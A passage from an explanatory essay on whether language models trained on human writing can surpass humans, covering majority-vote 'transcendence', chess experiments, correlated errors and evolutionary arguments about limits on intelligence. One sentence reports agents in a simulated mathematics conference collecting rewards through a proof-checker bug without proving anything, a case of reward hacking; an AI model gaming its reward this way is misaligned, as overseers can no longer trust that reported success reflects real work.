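Rare abilities also reduce the average penalty very little. Suppose that one prediction in a million involves finding a prime factor, as in the earlier list. A model that masters the skill lowers its penalty by 3.18 on those predictions, but by only about 0.000003 on average across all predictions. Lowering the average penalty on everything else by 0.001 would help about 300 times as much. A network with a limited number of weights will therefore use most of them for common text.

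Some abilities may be out of reach even if training rewards them heavily. The web contains worked examples of RSA, an encryption method whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring, so a perfect predictor of web text would have to break it. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay sees no reason to expect a network of realistic size, trained on a realistic amount of text, to become that good. Another replied that a system could be dangerous without being able to reverse a hash. There is a lot of room between the median person and a perfect predictor, and these extreme examples don't show where in that range a real model would stop.

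The text may also contain too little information. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) responds to Janus, a pseudonymous writer who held that the limit on what a model can learn from a dataset is everything about the world that could be inferred from all the data together, not the best performance in it. The essay argues that many theories of human psychology could fit everything people have written. Even a perfect reasoner couldn't always choose between them without doing experiments, and a model in pretraining can't do any.

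Skill at predicting other people's text also doesn't guarantee skill at writing. During pretraining, a model makes every prediction from real text, but when it writes, it has to continue from its own earlier output. A commenter who agrees with the AI researcher Yann LeCun on this point describes ChatGPT analysing a chess game and saying that the queen is gone when it is still on the board. The model then treats its mistake as true, and its later moves make less and less sense. If every word carried a 1% risk of such a mistake and the model could never recover from one, only 13% of 200-word texts would be free of them.

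That calculation holds only if the model never recovers from a mistake. People often notice mistakes while writing and correct them. A model could learn to do the same during reinforcement learning. *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors* (McGoldrick, 2026) notes that at this stage the model learns from text it has generated itself.

### What a model shows when asked

Even if a model has learned something that none of its sources knew, it may not reveal it. Cunningham illustrates this with two prompts about the planet Venus:

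- "Q: where will Venus be on June the 16th?"
- "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be"

Suppose the training text includes many observations of Venus that follow a cycle no astronomer has noticed, and the model has learned the cycle. If the prompt asks where Venus was on a certain date, the next text would normally be a person's answer, so a good predictor gives the position that astronomers would expect from their mistaken theory. If the prompt is instead an unfinished report of an observation made on that date, the next text would normally be Venus's actual position, so the model uses the cycle and gives a more accurate position than the astronomers would.

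If you asked this model whether the observations follow a cycle, it should say, as an astronomer would, that none is known. You could still find the cycle by collecting its predictions for hundreds of dates and studying them. Cunningham presents the case as hypothetical, and when he wrote, he knew of no clear example of a language model beating people in this way.

The unfinished sentence works because people write down where they saw Venus. For an unsolved problem, there may be no such text to predict. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* imagines a model that is somehow able to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Given the prompt "The solution to alignment is:", the model would probably still write that nobody has found one, because that is what people write. Training it to follow instructions might not help, since the people who write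 the sample answers don't know the solution either.

A prompt that claims to come from a 2050 textbook might not help either. On today's web, such a sentence would most likely come from a discussion of prompting or an eccentric forum, so the model would predict text that fits those sources. The essay suggests that drawing out the real answer might require a prompt with so much information that its author would have nearly worked out the answer already.

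Better prediction could make a model's visible performance worse. Children learning English often say "goed" for a while because they apply a rule more consistently than adults do, and they learn the exception later. The essay raises the possibility that a model could similarly go beyond its training text and then fall back as its predictions became more accurate. For example, if it applied a sound method more reliably than the people it learned from, further training might teach it to reproduce their mistakes. It might still have the better method, and reinforcement learning might then lead the model to use it.

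## How a model can outperform every person it imitates

A model that only imitates people can outperform every one of them, because it imitates the group rather than any one member. Proposition 1, the limit on perfect imitators, allows this if the sampling temperature is low or if people mostly answer the questions they are good at.

In the notation of that proposition, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues define transcendence by the following condition, where *f̂* is the trained model:

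R(*f̂*) > maxᵢ R(*f*ᵢ)

A model transcends its demonstrators if it scores higher on the test as a whole than the best of them, as in Cunningham's "strong" grade. It can therefore still get questions wrong that some of them answered correctly.

### Low temperature as a vote

If 60 of 100 people answer yes to a question, a model that imitates them learns to answer yes with 60% probability. At a sampling temperature of 1, it gives the minority's answer 40% of the time, but at a temperature near zero it almost always gives the majority's answer. Lowering the temperature therefore works like taking a majority vote among the people in the training data.

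According to Proposition 2 of Zhang, Zhu and colleagues' paper, if a model would beat the best demonstrator by always giving its most probable answer, it also beats that demonstrator when sampled at any temperature below some threshold. The converse also holds. As the temperature falls towards zero, the model's expected score approaches the score of its most probable answers. If that score is higher than the best demonstrator's, the model's expected score must exceed the demonstrator's before the temperature reaches zero.

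Even with a single demonstrator, the most common answer can be better than the demonstrator's own answers if the mistakes are random (Proposition 3). Suppose a pupil knows every answer on a test with four options per question, but picks at random 40% of the time. He gives the right answer 70% of the time (60% on purpose and 10% by luck) and each wrong answer 10% of the time. With enough of his answers to learn from, a model at a temperature near zero gives the most common answer to each question and gets everything right. This would work even if he picked at random 90% of the time, since he would still give the right answer 32.5% of the time and each wrong one 22.5%.

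Proposition 4 covers specialists. A chemist and a lawyer take a test that is half chemistry and half law, again with four options per question. Each is perfect in their own field and guesses in the other, so each scores 62.5%. On a chemistry question, the average of their probabilities is 62.5% for the right answer and 12.5% for each wrong one. The same holds for law, so at a low temperature the model answers both halves correctly. The test has to cover both fields for the model to outperform both people, because nobody can beat the chemist on chemistry alone.

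Both results depend on the mistakes being evenly spread. If two lawyers and one chemist answered a chemistry question, and both lawyers chose the same wrong option, that option would win the vote two to one.

### Independent and shared mistakes

The mathematics of such votes goes back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. The theorem applies to yes-or-no questions and assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above 50%, and that the voters' errors are independent (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021). Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right grows with the number of voters and approaches 100%.

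Suppose 101 people each answer 60% of a set of questions correctly. If their errors are independent, most of them will be right on about 98% of the questions. A model that had learned their answers would score 60% at a temperature of 1 and about 98% at a temperature near zero, far above anyone it learned from.

Now suppose that everyone makes the same mistake on 30% of the questions, and that each person is right about 86% of the time on the rest. Each still scores 60% overall, because 86% of 70% is 60%. But the majority is now wrong on all of the 30% and almost always right on the others, so it scores only about 70%, and adding more people with the same misconception wouldn't raise that figure.

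*Odds Law* (2026) includes a general version of this result. When errors have common causes, the chance that the majority of a very large group is wrong equals the chance that the question is one that each voter is more likely to get wrong than right. In the example, that chance is 30%. If common causes make a question harder but each voter is still more likely to be right than wrong, a majority vote can still be reliable, but it needs more voters. If people were right 51% of the time on the difficult questions, it would need thousands.

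People can make the same mistake without influencing one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that jurors who vote in secret have still heard the same witnesses, so their errors will coincide if a witness lied convincingly. Likewise, two people who have never met may write the same falsehood online because they used the same textbook. The errors in human text are therefore never fully independent, and how much a model can gain from voting varies by subject.

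### Chess models that outplayed their players

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested their theory on chess, where every player has a numerical rating. They started from about a billion games that people played on the website Lichess in 2023 and trained models with 50 million weights to continue written records of the moves. The highest player rating allowed in the training games was 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for a third. The models were given no ratings, rules or view of the board.

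Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three strength settings. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, though the paper's text at one point gives a rating nearer 1450 for the model capped at 1000. A player rated 1500 can expect to win about 95% of the points against one rated 1000. At a temperature of 1, neither model exceeded its cap, as Proposition 1 predicts.

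These ratings are indirect, because the researchers rated Stockfish by having it play programs that imitate human players, and then rated their own models against Stockfish. But the margin of error on Stockfish's ratings was about 45 to 59 points, too small to explain a gain of several hundred points.

Much of the gain came from a few decisive positions. A weak player often makes reasonable moves for most of a game and then gives away a queen. If different players blunder in different ways, the model gives each blunder a small probability, and a low temperature removes these blunders. To check this, the researchers took 100 games by the model with the 1000 cap. For each move chosen at the low temperature, they sampled 100 alternatives at a temperature of 1 and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each. The low temperature improved that chance by an average of 2.15 percentage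 points per move, with little change in many positions and more than 5 points in some. In one position, only one rook move let Black avoid heavy losses, and the model's probability converged on it as the temperature fell.

The model trained on games capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the mistakes in those games were too similar. In positions that had come up more than 100 times, they found that players' choices of move varied most in the games capped at 1000 and least in those capped at 1500. On their account, a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random errors. A player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000 in the same way, because the stronger player knows things about chess that the weaker one doesn't, and a vote among players who lack that knowledge can't supply it.

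This explanation fits the theory, but it rests on only three models, and the positions that were common enough to measure are mainly from the start and end of the game. The results would also fit a simpler explanation, that a small network playing without a board levels off at around 1500 whichever games it learns from.

### Denoising, selection and generalisation

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can outperform every person it imitates. In denoising, people's separate mistakes cancel out, as in a vote. In selection, the model answers each question as the people who know about it would. In generalisation, it combines what different people know to answer a question that none of them could answer alone.

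Selection works when people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a hydrologist gets 90% of questions about water right and 30% of questions about insects, and an entomologist has the opposite scores. On a test with equal numbers of both questions, each person scores 60%. If each wrote 80% of the training answers in their own field, a model that imitated them would score 78%, even at a temperature of 1. If each had written half the answers in each field, the model would score 60%, and if each had written 80% of the answers in the other's field, it would score 42%.

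For two experts, *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues prove that transcendence at a temperature of 1 requires

E[(*r*ₓ(*f*ₐ) − *r*ₓ(*f*_b)) (*g*(*a*|*x*) − *g*(*b*|*x*))] > 0

Here *r*ₓ(*f*ₐ) is expert *a*'s expected score on question *x*, and *g*(*a*|*x*) is the probability that *a* wrote its training answer. The first bracket is positive when *a* is better at the question, and the second is positive when *a* is more likely to have answered it. Their product has to be positive on average, so the better expert on a question must tend to be the one who answers it. In the example, the product is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 on both subjects.

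This condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose the hydrologist also gets 95% of insect questions right, while the entomologist gets 90% and still writes most of the answers about insects. The average product is still positive, at 0.165. But the hydrologist now scores 92.5% on the whole test and the model only 84.5%, because every answer the model takes from the entomologist lowers its expected score. In the proof, beating both experts requires two inequalities to hold, one for each expert. The condition is their sum, which can be positive even when one inequality fails.

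Abreu and colleagues tested the three routes in an invented world. They took a network of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and replaced the people and places with fictional ones so that no language model could already have been trained on the facts. They created simulated experts, each with its own version of the network, in which some facts were correct and others had a wrong name of the right type, such as the wrong country. They generated paragraphs of simple sentences from each expert's version, trained a language model on them, and tested whether it could complete sentences with the correct name.

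In the denoising experiment, each expert knew a random share of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model got more than 80% of the answers right when it always chose its most probable answer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to 20%. On average, only 20 of the 100 experts know any given fact, so most of them are wrong. But their wrong answers are scattered over many names, so the right answer is usually the most common one even without a majority.

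To study selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each expert better knowledge of some than of others. They also varied α, which sets how closely experts kept to their own fields. An expert wrote down a fact with probability α*s* + (1 − α), where *s* is the expert's accuracy in that cluster. When α is 1, an expert who is right about 5% of a cluster writes down 5% of its facts. When α is 0.8, the same expert writes down 24% and gets most of them wrong. The model's accuracy rose with α, and with enough experts it was nearly perfect, although each expert knew only 1% or 10% of all the facts.

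Generalisation was harder. Each expert knew one cluster, and the test questions joined two facts from different clusters. One might ask for the capital of the country where a painter was born, when one expert knows the painter's birthplace and another knows the capital. To show the model this kind of question, the training text included up to 80,000 joined facts that a single expert could have known. The model, a version of Llama 3.2 with a billion weights, learned the separate facts almost perfectly. But it answered only 34% of the new joined questions correctly, compared with 20% for a shortcut such as always guessing the most common name of the right type. Writing the single facts in more varied ways raised the model's score to 37%.

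Accuracy rose above 60% when the model wrote out the intermediate step, naming the country before its capital. Abreu and colleagues note that this turns generalisation into selection, because each step becomes a question that some expert could answer. Current models that reason in text before they answer can therefore avoid the difficulty of combining facts without writing anything down. The simulated world can't show how often human text contains two facts that would answer an open question if someone combined them.

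### Cunningham's five mechanisms

Cunningham had described the same three routes in 2023, calling them noise, specialisation and interpolation. He also explained that specialisation will make a model do worse than the average person on subjects such as astrology and conspiracy theories, because the people who write most about them are the least reliable and the model answers like the typical writer. When he asked GPT-4 in October 2023 about the characteristics of Virgos, it listed them as though they were facts.

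His example of interpolation uses three unknown numbers, which we can treat as the weights of three parcels on a pair of scales. The display shows the weight on the left minus the weight on the right. With all three parcels on the left, it reads 10 kg. Dan sees the second parcel move to the right and the reading fall to 4 kg, so that parcel weighs 3 kg, half the change. Eve sees the third parcel move instead and the reading fall to 6 kg, so that one weighs 2 kg. Neither can predict the reading if both parcels move, because each knows the weight of only one of them. A model that has learned from both their records can work out that the reading will fall by 6 kg and another 4 kg, to zero.

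Dan and Eve could also have worked it out by talking to each other, so the model has outperformed each of them but not the pair. Its advantage is that it has read the notes of millions of people, most of whom will never talk to each other. The notes also have to record observations for the model to outperform the people who wrote them. Cunningham conjectures that if Dan and Eve had written down guesses about every possible arrangement of the parcels, the model would have learned the average of their beliefs and done worse than Dan on the arrangements he had seen.

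The other two mechanisms are outside Abreu and colleagues' taxonomy. One is better priors. A learner's priors are its assumptions about the world before it sees the data, and they determine which patterns it finds. The hypothetical model that found a cycle in observations of Venus is an example. Cunningham also cites research from the 1950s onwards in which simple statistical formulas made better clinical judgements than experts when there were only a few facts to weigh. That research doesn't concern language models, but it shows that a machine can draw better conclusions than experts from the same information.

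The last mechanism is tacit knowledge, which people can use but can't put into words, as when they recognise good work they couldn't have produced. Cunningham cites a 2022 study by Stiennon and colleagues in which people preferred a model's summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. He cautions that the human writers may not have been aiming for what the raters were asked to reward. The model was also trained on ratings, so its training went beyond strict imitation.

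Noise and specialisation among the people it imitates are enough for a model to beat the best individual. A model needs interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge to beat the best answer that anyone gives to each question, which is Cunningham's "super-strong" grade. Abreu and colleagues leave out what they call "skill discovery", so their experiments don't test whether a model can acquire an ability that none of its sources had.

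### Asking for an expert

A model can imitate some of the people in its training data rather than all of them at once. Suppose amateurs write nine tenths of the text on a subject and are right half the time, while experts write the rest and are right 90% of the time. A model that imitates all of this text at a temperature of 1 is right 54% of the time. If the prompt indicates that an expert is writing, a good predictor imitates the experts and is right 90% of the time. This is called conditioning, and it moves the model's output away from the middle of the human range without changing its weights.

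Chess again allows a clean test, because game records can include the players' ratings. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a model called Allie on 91 million fast games from Lichess, with both players' ratings at the start of each record. Allie represents a rating as a blend of a "weak" signal for 500 and a "strong" signal for 3000, so a rating of 2500 is one fifth weak and four fifths strong. Several versions of Allie then played 7,483 games against 2,412 people online.

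When they set Allie to its opponent's rating and drew its moves at a temperature of 1, it played at an estimated 1134 against people rated 1100 and at 2136 against people rated 2500. The same network could play like a beginner or a strong club player, depending on the rating at the start of the game record. Even when they set the rating to 2500 and had Allie always choose the most probable move, it reached only 2260 against its strongest opponents.

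Zhang, Jacob and colleagues closed the gap with search, in which the program explores possible continuations before it moves. Allie explored about 50 per move on average, and more in positions where it predicted that a person would stop to think. It played at a rating of 2528, about grandmaster level, against the same class of opponent. Its information about good moves and winning positions still came entirely from human games, so the improvement came from extra computation at each move. An expert's moves are the result of thinking, and a network that answers immediately can't always reproduce them, even when prompted to.

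Conditioning also fails if the training data don't connect the label with skill. *ChessGPT* (2023), an early attempt to combine chess with language, hardly changed its play when the prompt gave a different rating. In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) made a chess network's choice of moves shift smoothly with the rating in a written prompt. But in *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained a model on written descriptions of playing style, and asking it for strong or weak play didn't change how well it played. The model had learned from players rated 1800 and above, and no description in its training data went with weak play.

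Most web pages carry no rating, but they contain clues to the writer's expertise, such as vocabulary and the site they appear on. Cunningham quotes a blogger who remarked that ChatGPT gives more intelligent answers to more intelligent questions, just as it answers Spanish questions in Spanish. But a model may rely on misleading clues, since a confident amateur can sound like an expert.

A model that perfectly imitates the people who share a label performs at their average level, because Proposition 1 applies within that group too. A low temperature can then remove some of the experts' random errors. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also mention Decision Transformer, a model that learns from records of attempts at a task, each labelled with its score. Users can ask it for a higher score than any in the records, and it can then do better than the best of them. Requests outside the range of the training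 data don't always have the intended effect. When Siu and Istead asked for ratings below those in their training data, the model partly went back to stronger play.

### Mistakes that everyone shares

Voting, selecting and asking for an expert all fail when everyone who wrote about a question made the same mistake, because the data then contains no better answer for a low temperature to favour and no better-informed writer for the model to imitate. If most people hold a misconception but rarely write about the subject, and the few who know better write often, selection can still let the model learn the right answer.

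Votes among language models illustrate the problem, since the models learn from much of the same text. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of them.

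*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models are more likely to make the same errors when they are more accurate or come from the same developer. This resembles the chess result, where the stronger players' choices varied less and voting did not improve play.

As Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, even a perfect method of choosing between models' answers fails on questions that every model gets wrong. All 67 models in the study failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, so choosing between their answers could solve at most 94.8% of the problems. A model that chooses between people's answers is limited in the same way. Generalisation can get past this limit by producing an answer that nobody gave, but only if the facts it combines are correct and someone has written them down.

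In the 1970s, most doctors believed that stress and excess acid caused stomach ulcers. A model trained on the medical literature of the time would have given that answer at any sampling temperature, and prompting it to answer as a leading specialist would only have made the language more technical. In the early 1980s, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall examined samples from patients' stomachs and found a bacterium that turned out to cause many ulcers.

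## What natural selection favoured and what designers train for

So far, human performance has served as a fixed mark against which to measure machines. Natural selection produced the brains that set that mark. If it had already pushed intelligence as far as intelligence can go, machines could at best draw level with people, whatever data they learned from. The argument that it hadn't has three premises and a conclusion:

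1. Natural selection favoured fitness, an organism's expected reproductive success, and favoured intelligence only as a means to it.
2. Intelligence has costs, so selection kept an increase only where the increase paid for itself in offspring.
3. Designers can reward performance on a task directly, and they can pay costs that no animal could.
4. The human level therefore marks how far selection had got, not a limit on intelligence.

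Suppose a walker runs out of food and turns back partway up a mountain. You can infer something about her supplies from where she turned back, but nothing about the mountain's height. Similarly, the argument holds that the level of human intelligence reflects the constraints under which it evolved and doesn't show how high intelligence can go. The argument leaves open whether the limit is far above human level or just above it, since the walker could have run out of food ten metres below the summit.

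### Intelligence as a means to fitness

The premise about fitness is close to true by definition. It matters more how often greater intelligence also meant more offspring, which happened often enough for intelligence to evolve several times. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) points out that the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses still evolved good memories, visual communication and tool use. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to retrieve a bucket of food. These lineages have reached different levels of intelligence, all below ours. People exceed the octopus's level, so it was clearly not a limit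 on intelligence, and we have no obvious reason to treat our own level differently.

Greater intelligence doesn't always lead to more offspring, however. A larger brain uses more energy, and a cleverer animal may take longer to grow up. In a very dangerous environment, most animals die before they can make much use of what they have learned. Suppose a mutation makes an animal cleverer at finding food, which raises its expected number of offspring by 2%, but also delays adulthood by a season, which lowers that number by 3%. Selection will tend to remove the mutation. An AI designer facing a similar choice would probably accept longer training to get a more capable system.

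Under natural selection, useful mutations can still disappear by chance, and slightly harmful ones can spread, so the second premise is an approximation. This doesn't support the idea of a limit, because a level of performance that depends partly on luck is no better a guide to what is possible than one set by selection alone.

A harder objection, which the selection argument can't rule out, is that some of the energy demands may come from intelligence itself rather than from animal bodies. If each further gain in problem-solving needed ten times as much computation as the one before, designers would face the same steep rise in energy use as animals, but with electricity instead of food. They could push intelligence further than natural selection did, but perhaps not much further.

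### Why has nothing better evolved?

If greater intelligence is possible and useful, why did no animal evolve it? Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, ask this kind of question about proposals to improve people with drugs or genetic changes. Their "evolutionary optimality challenge" is to explain why we don't already have a change if it would be an improvement. If there is no good explanation, they suspect the change has a hidden drawback. An updated version of the work, *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), gives the example of mice that became more sensitive to pain when scientists engineered them to have better memories.

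For machines, the challenge can be used to check the selection argument against its main alternative, which is that no higher level of intelligence exists. That would be one possible explanation if nobody could say why selection did not produce a higher level. Bostrom and Sandberg describe three kinds of answer to the challenge.

**Changed trade-offs.** Natural selection adapted our ancestors to life as hunter-gatherers, and a trade-off that was right for them may be wrong now. Bostrom and colleagues give attention as an example. People who lived among predators and hostile neighbours needed to notice movement at the edge of their vision, while an office worker needs to concentrate on a spreadsheet for hours. Being more focused and less alert could therefore be an improvement today. A machine in a data centre has no predators to watch for, so its designers can give up that kind of alertness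 entirely.

Contraceptives are the clearest case of a difference between what selection favours and what we value. Selection favours reproduction, so naturally people never evolved a way to switch off their fertility at will, though many value that control. Bostrom and Sandberg compare such cases to a mediocre technician who could never design a car but could turn the latest BMW into a device for collecting rain, because the car's designers weren't trying to collect rain.

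This answer works well for abilities that did little for our ancestors' fitness, such as proving theorems, but less well for abilities that both we and selection favour, such as good eyesight. If the selection argument is right, machines should outperform people most easily at tasks that mattered least to survival. Arithmetic, which computers do far faster than any person can, fits this pattern. So does the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's observation in a 2025 interview that AI systems can solve difficult mathematics problems, which almost no animal can do, but can't keep learning throughout their lives, which all mammals can do.

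**Materials evolution could not produce.** Some improvements need materials that organisms can't make. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that evolution could have produced diamond tooth enamel or high-performance silicon chips to assist the brain, however useful they might have been. They add that the lack of a material doesn't explain why an improvement never evolved if evolution could have achieved the same effect by other means. The lack of silicon chips can therefore explain why no animal calculates as fast as a computer, but not why no animal has a better arrangement of ordinary neurons.

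Natural selection may also fail to reach an improvement because every small step towards it makes things worse. The human appendix easily becomes infected, which could be fatal before surgery existed, so our ancestors might have been better off without one. But a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected than a larger one. Selection works through small changes that must each be beneficial, so it may have been unable to eliminate the appendix by gradually shrinking it. A surgeon can remove the whole organ at once, and an engineer can likewise replace an entire design without building a series of worse ones.

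Time is a third constraint. If a mutation raises fitness by 0.1%, the odds that a given person carries it grow by about 0.1% per generation. To spread from one person in 10,000 to half the population, it needs about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years at 25 years per generation. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, or 200 generations. Even if such a mutation had made people much better at reading or algebra, it would hardly have begun to spread.

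These answers explain how intelligence could have stayed below what is possible, but Bostrom and Sandberg were writing about changes to existing humans. They note that fitting a car with new wheels for icy roads is much easier than designing and building a car from scratch. AI developers can't start from a working brain and adjust it. Even if selection left plenty of room for intelligence above the human level, engineers might not be able to build anything that reaches that level.

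### Rewards that designers choose

The third premise, that designers can reward performance directly, is too simple, because a training target is also only a proxy for intelligence. A model can lower its prediction error by memorising text, and it can earn a high rating by sounding confident. The agents at the simulated mathematics conference earned rewards through a bug in the proof checker without proving the conjectures. Similarly, an appetite for rich food helped our ancestors survive but now contributes to obesity.

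Designers do have advantages over selection, though. They can notice that a target is rewarding the wrong thing and change it. They can set a smooth series of increasingly difficult tests, as Shulman and Bostrom describe, so that a system always has something to learn from. They can also keep the parts of a system that work and repair the rest, whereas selection acts on whole organisms. If an unusually clever animal dies of an infection at the age of two, its better brain is lost along with its weak immune system.

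Selection also adds information slowly. Bostrom and colleagues cite an estimate that it can add only a few bits to the genome per generation, which is the information in a few yes-or-no answers. A round of training can adjust every weight in a network. Not every adjustment is useful, but feedback doesn't take a generation to arrive.

But testing whole organisms in the real world had benefits too. An animal that misjudged the strength of a branch fell, whereas a model can be rewarded for a wrong answer if the scoring program has an error. Every ability that mattered to survival was also tested. Designers have to choose what to test, and an ability they leave out may not develop. This may help explain why models can be excellent at mathematics and poor at things most animals do easily.

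Realistic tests are also hard to recreate. As Shulman and Bostrom note, evolution had the physical world to work with, whereas a detailed simulation would need enormous amounts of computation. Robots could practise in the real world, but only at the speed of real life, and repeating important evolutionary developments that way might take millions of years. But Shulman and Bostrom doubt that a close copy of nature would be the best place to develop intelligence. They think an artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning would probably be more efficient.

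The premise is therefore strongest for tasks where designers have a good test, such as games with a clear winner. It is weakest where the evaluation problem applies, because designers can correct a bad target only if they can tell that the behaviour it rewards is bad.

### What our own existence can show

Some writers draw a more optimistic conclusion from evolution. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that since evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding, people can probably produce it too, and before long. In the lecture slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman describes evolution as putting an upper bound on the difficulty of building intelligence. Human engineers have theories, plans and foresight, and if these speed up the search, the problem should be easier for them than it was for evolution.

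Intelligence may have been extremely unlikely to evolve, even though it evolved on Earth. Anyone who asks how intelligence evolved must live on a planet where it did, even if that happened on only one planet in a trillion. This is an observation selection effect, in which the conditions needed for someone to make an observation determine what they can observe. Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use to find their way. If sonar were extremely unlikely to evolve, we would probably live on a planet without it, so finding it here is evidence that it isn't extremely unlikely.

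Shulman and Bostrom compare a universe where most planets with life develop human-level intelligence with one where only one in 10^1000 does. Every civilisation in either universe would find that its ancestors had evolved intelligence. To choose between the two, we need a rule for reasoning from our own existence, and philosophers disagree about what it should be.

The two main rules give different answers to this puzzle. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or 1,000 if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find that your room number is between 1 and 10. How likely is heads?

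- Under the **self-sampling assumption**, you reason as if you were a random choice from the people who exist. With heads, you were certain to get a number from 1 to 10. With tails, the chance was 1%. Heads is therefore 100 times as likely as tails, or 100/101.
- The **self-indication assumption** adds that your existence favours possibilities with more people in your situation. Before you see the number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads because it creates 100 times as many people. Seeing a low number exactly cancels this, so the answer is 50%.

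Applied to evolution, the self-indication assumption overwhelmingly favours a universe where intelligence evolves easily over one where it doesn't, because the first contains far more beings like us. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will be suspicious of such a strong conclusion drawn from almost no biological evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption, if we count only intelligent beings, the fact that we evolved doesn't favour either universe, so we need other evidence to judge which one we live in.

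The repeated evolution of clever animals is one such piece of evidence. Observers had to find intelligence among their own ancestors, but they didn't have to find it in octopuses and crows as well, so the step from a primitive nervous system to a clever animal was probably not extraordinarily difficult. It is still possible that the wormlike common ancestor already had an unusually promising nervous system, or that the step from crow-like to human intelligence required great luck.

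The timing of evolution provides further evidence. Suppose that intelligence requires several "hard steps" in sequence, each of which would typically take longer than the whole period during which a planet can support life. Among the rare planets where all *n* steps succeed in time, the chance that they had succeeded by an earlier time *t* is about

(*t*/*T*)ⁿ

where *T* is the whole habitable period. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and the planet may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion. With seven hard steps, the formula gives (4.5/5.6)⁷, or about 22%, so only about a fifth of successful planets would have developed intelligence as early as ours. Much larger numbers of hard steps are therefore unlikely. The same model suggests that at most one occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

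Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the optimistic argument without defeating it. The effect weakens the claim that human intelligence is not the limit much less. Even if human intelligence arose by chance on only one planet in 10^1000, that would show how hard it was to reach, but higher intelligence could still be possible.

Human history gives some reason to expect that intelligence can exceed our level. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the first species to develop advanced technology may prevent others from doing so, as humans have by driving other species to extinction and becoming the dominant tool-user. If intelligence rises gradually, the first species to become intelligent enough for technology will probably be only a little above that threshold when it begins to study the limits of intelligence. Human intelligence would then be closer to the minimum needed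 for civilisation than to the highest level possible.

### The cost of repeating evolution

One way to produce intelligence would be to run evolution again on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computation this would take by counting the neurons it would have to simulate. The world has about 10^19 insects. If each has 10^5 neurons, like a fruit fly, that makes 10^24 neurons, which they multiplied by ten to allow for all other animals. Humans add very little to this total, since there were fewer than ten million of them before farming.

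The simulation would have to cover a billion years of these 10^25 neurons. To finish in one year, it would need a computer that performs between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, according to Shulman and Bostrom. The fastest supercomputer in 2012 performed 10^16 operations per second. The range is wide because nobody knows how much detail about each neuron matters.

The upper figure follows from their assumptions, but the lower one seems to be wrong. Their least demanding model of a neuron needs about one operation per second. Multiplying this by 10^25 neurons and a speed-up of a billion gives 10^34 operations per second, not 10^31. The next table shows the total number of operations at each level of detail, alongside the number needed to simulate a single human brain of 10^11 neurons for 20 years.

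| Model of a neuron | Operations per neuron per second | Total to repeat evolution | Total for one brain over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly abstract | 1 | 3 × 10^41 | 6 × 10^19 |
| Simple | 1,000 | 3 × 10^44 | 6 × 10^22 |
| Electrically realistic | 1.2 million | 4 × 10^47 | 8 × 10^25 |
| Most detailed | 12 billion | 4 × 10^51 | 8 × 10^29 |

Training today's AI models takes far less computation. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 trained on fewer than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning, and a commenter there points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. Even the published low estimate of 10^31 operations per second comes to about 3 × 10^38 over a year, roughly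 three trillion times 10^26. With the corrected low estimate, the ratio is a thousand times larger.

Part of the difference must come from the inefficiency of natural selection as a search for intelligence. It mostly selects for other traits, and mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring. It also makes no use of the tendency of similar mutations to have similar effects, which an engineer would exploit. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding such waste might save 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and saw no good way to narrow this range.

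But AI developers aren't conducting the same search as evolution, so the ratio doesn't measure how much better they are at searching. A language model learns from text written by millions of people whose minds had already evolved, so it doesn't have to invent language or discover that numbers can be multiplied. Similarly, a student who learns calculus in a year is doing a different task from the mathematicians who spent a century developing it.

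This head start also makes the observation selection effect less important for current AI. If human intelligence was an extraordinary accident, engineers who tried to evolve it from nothing might never succeed. Developers who train on human writing can use the results of that accident without repeating it. However, they then depend on human material, which is why people worry about a ceiling at human level.

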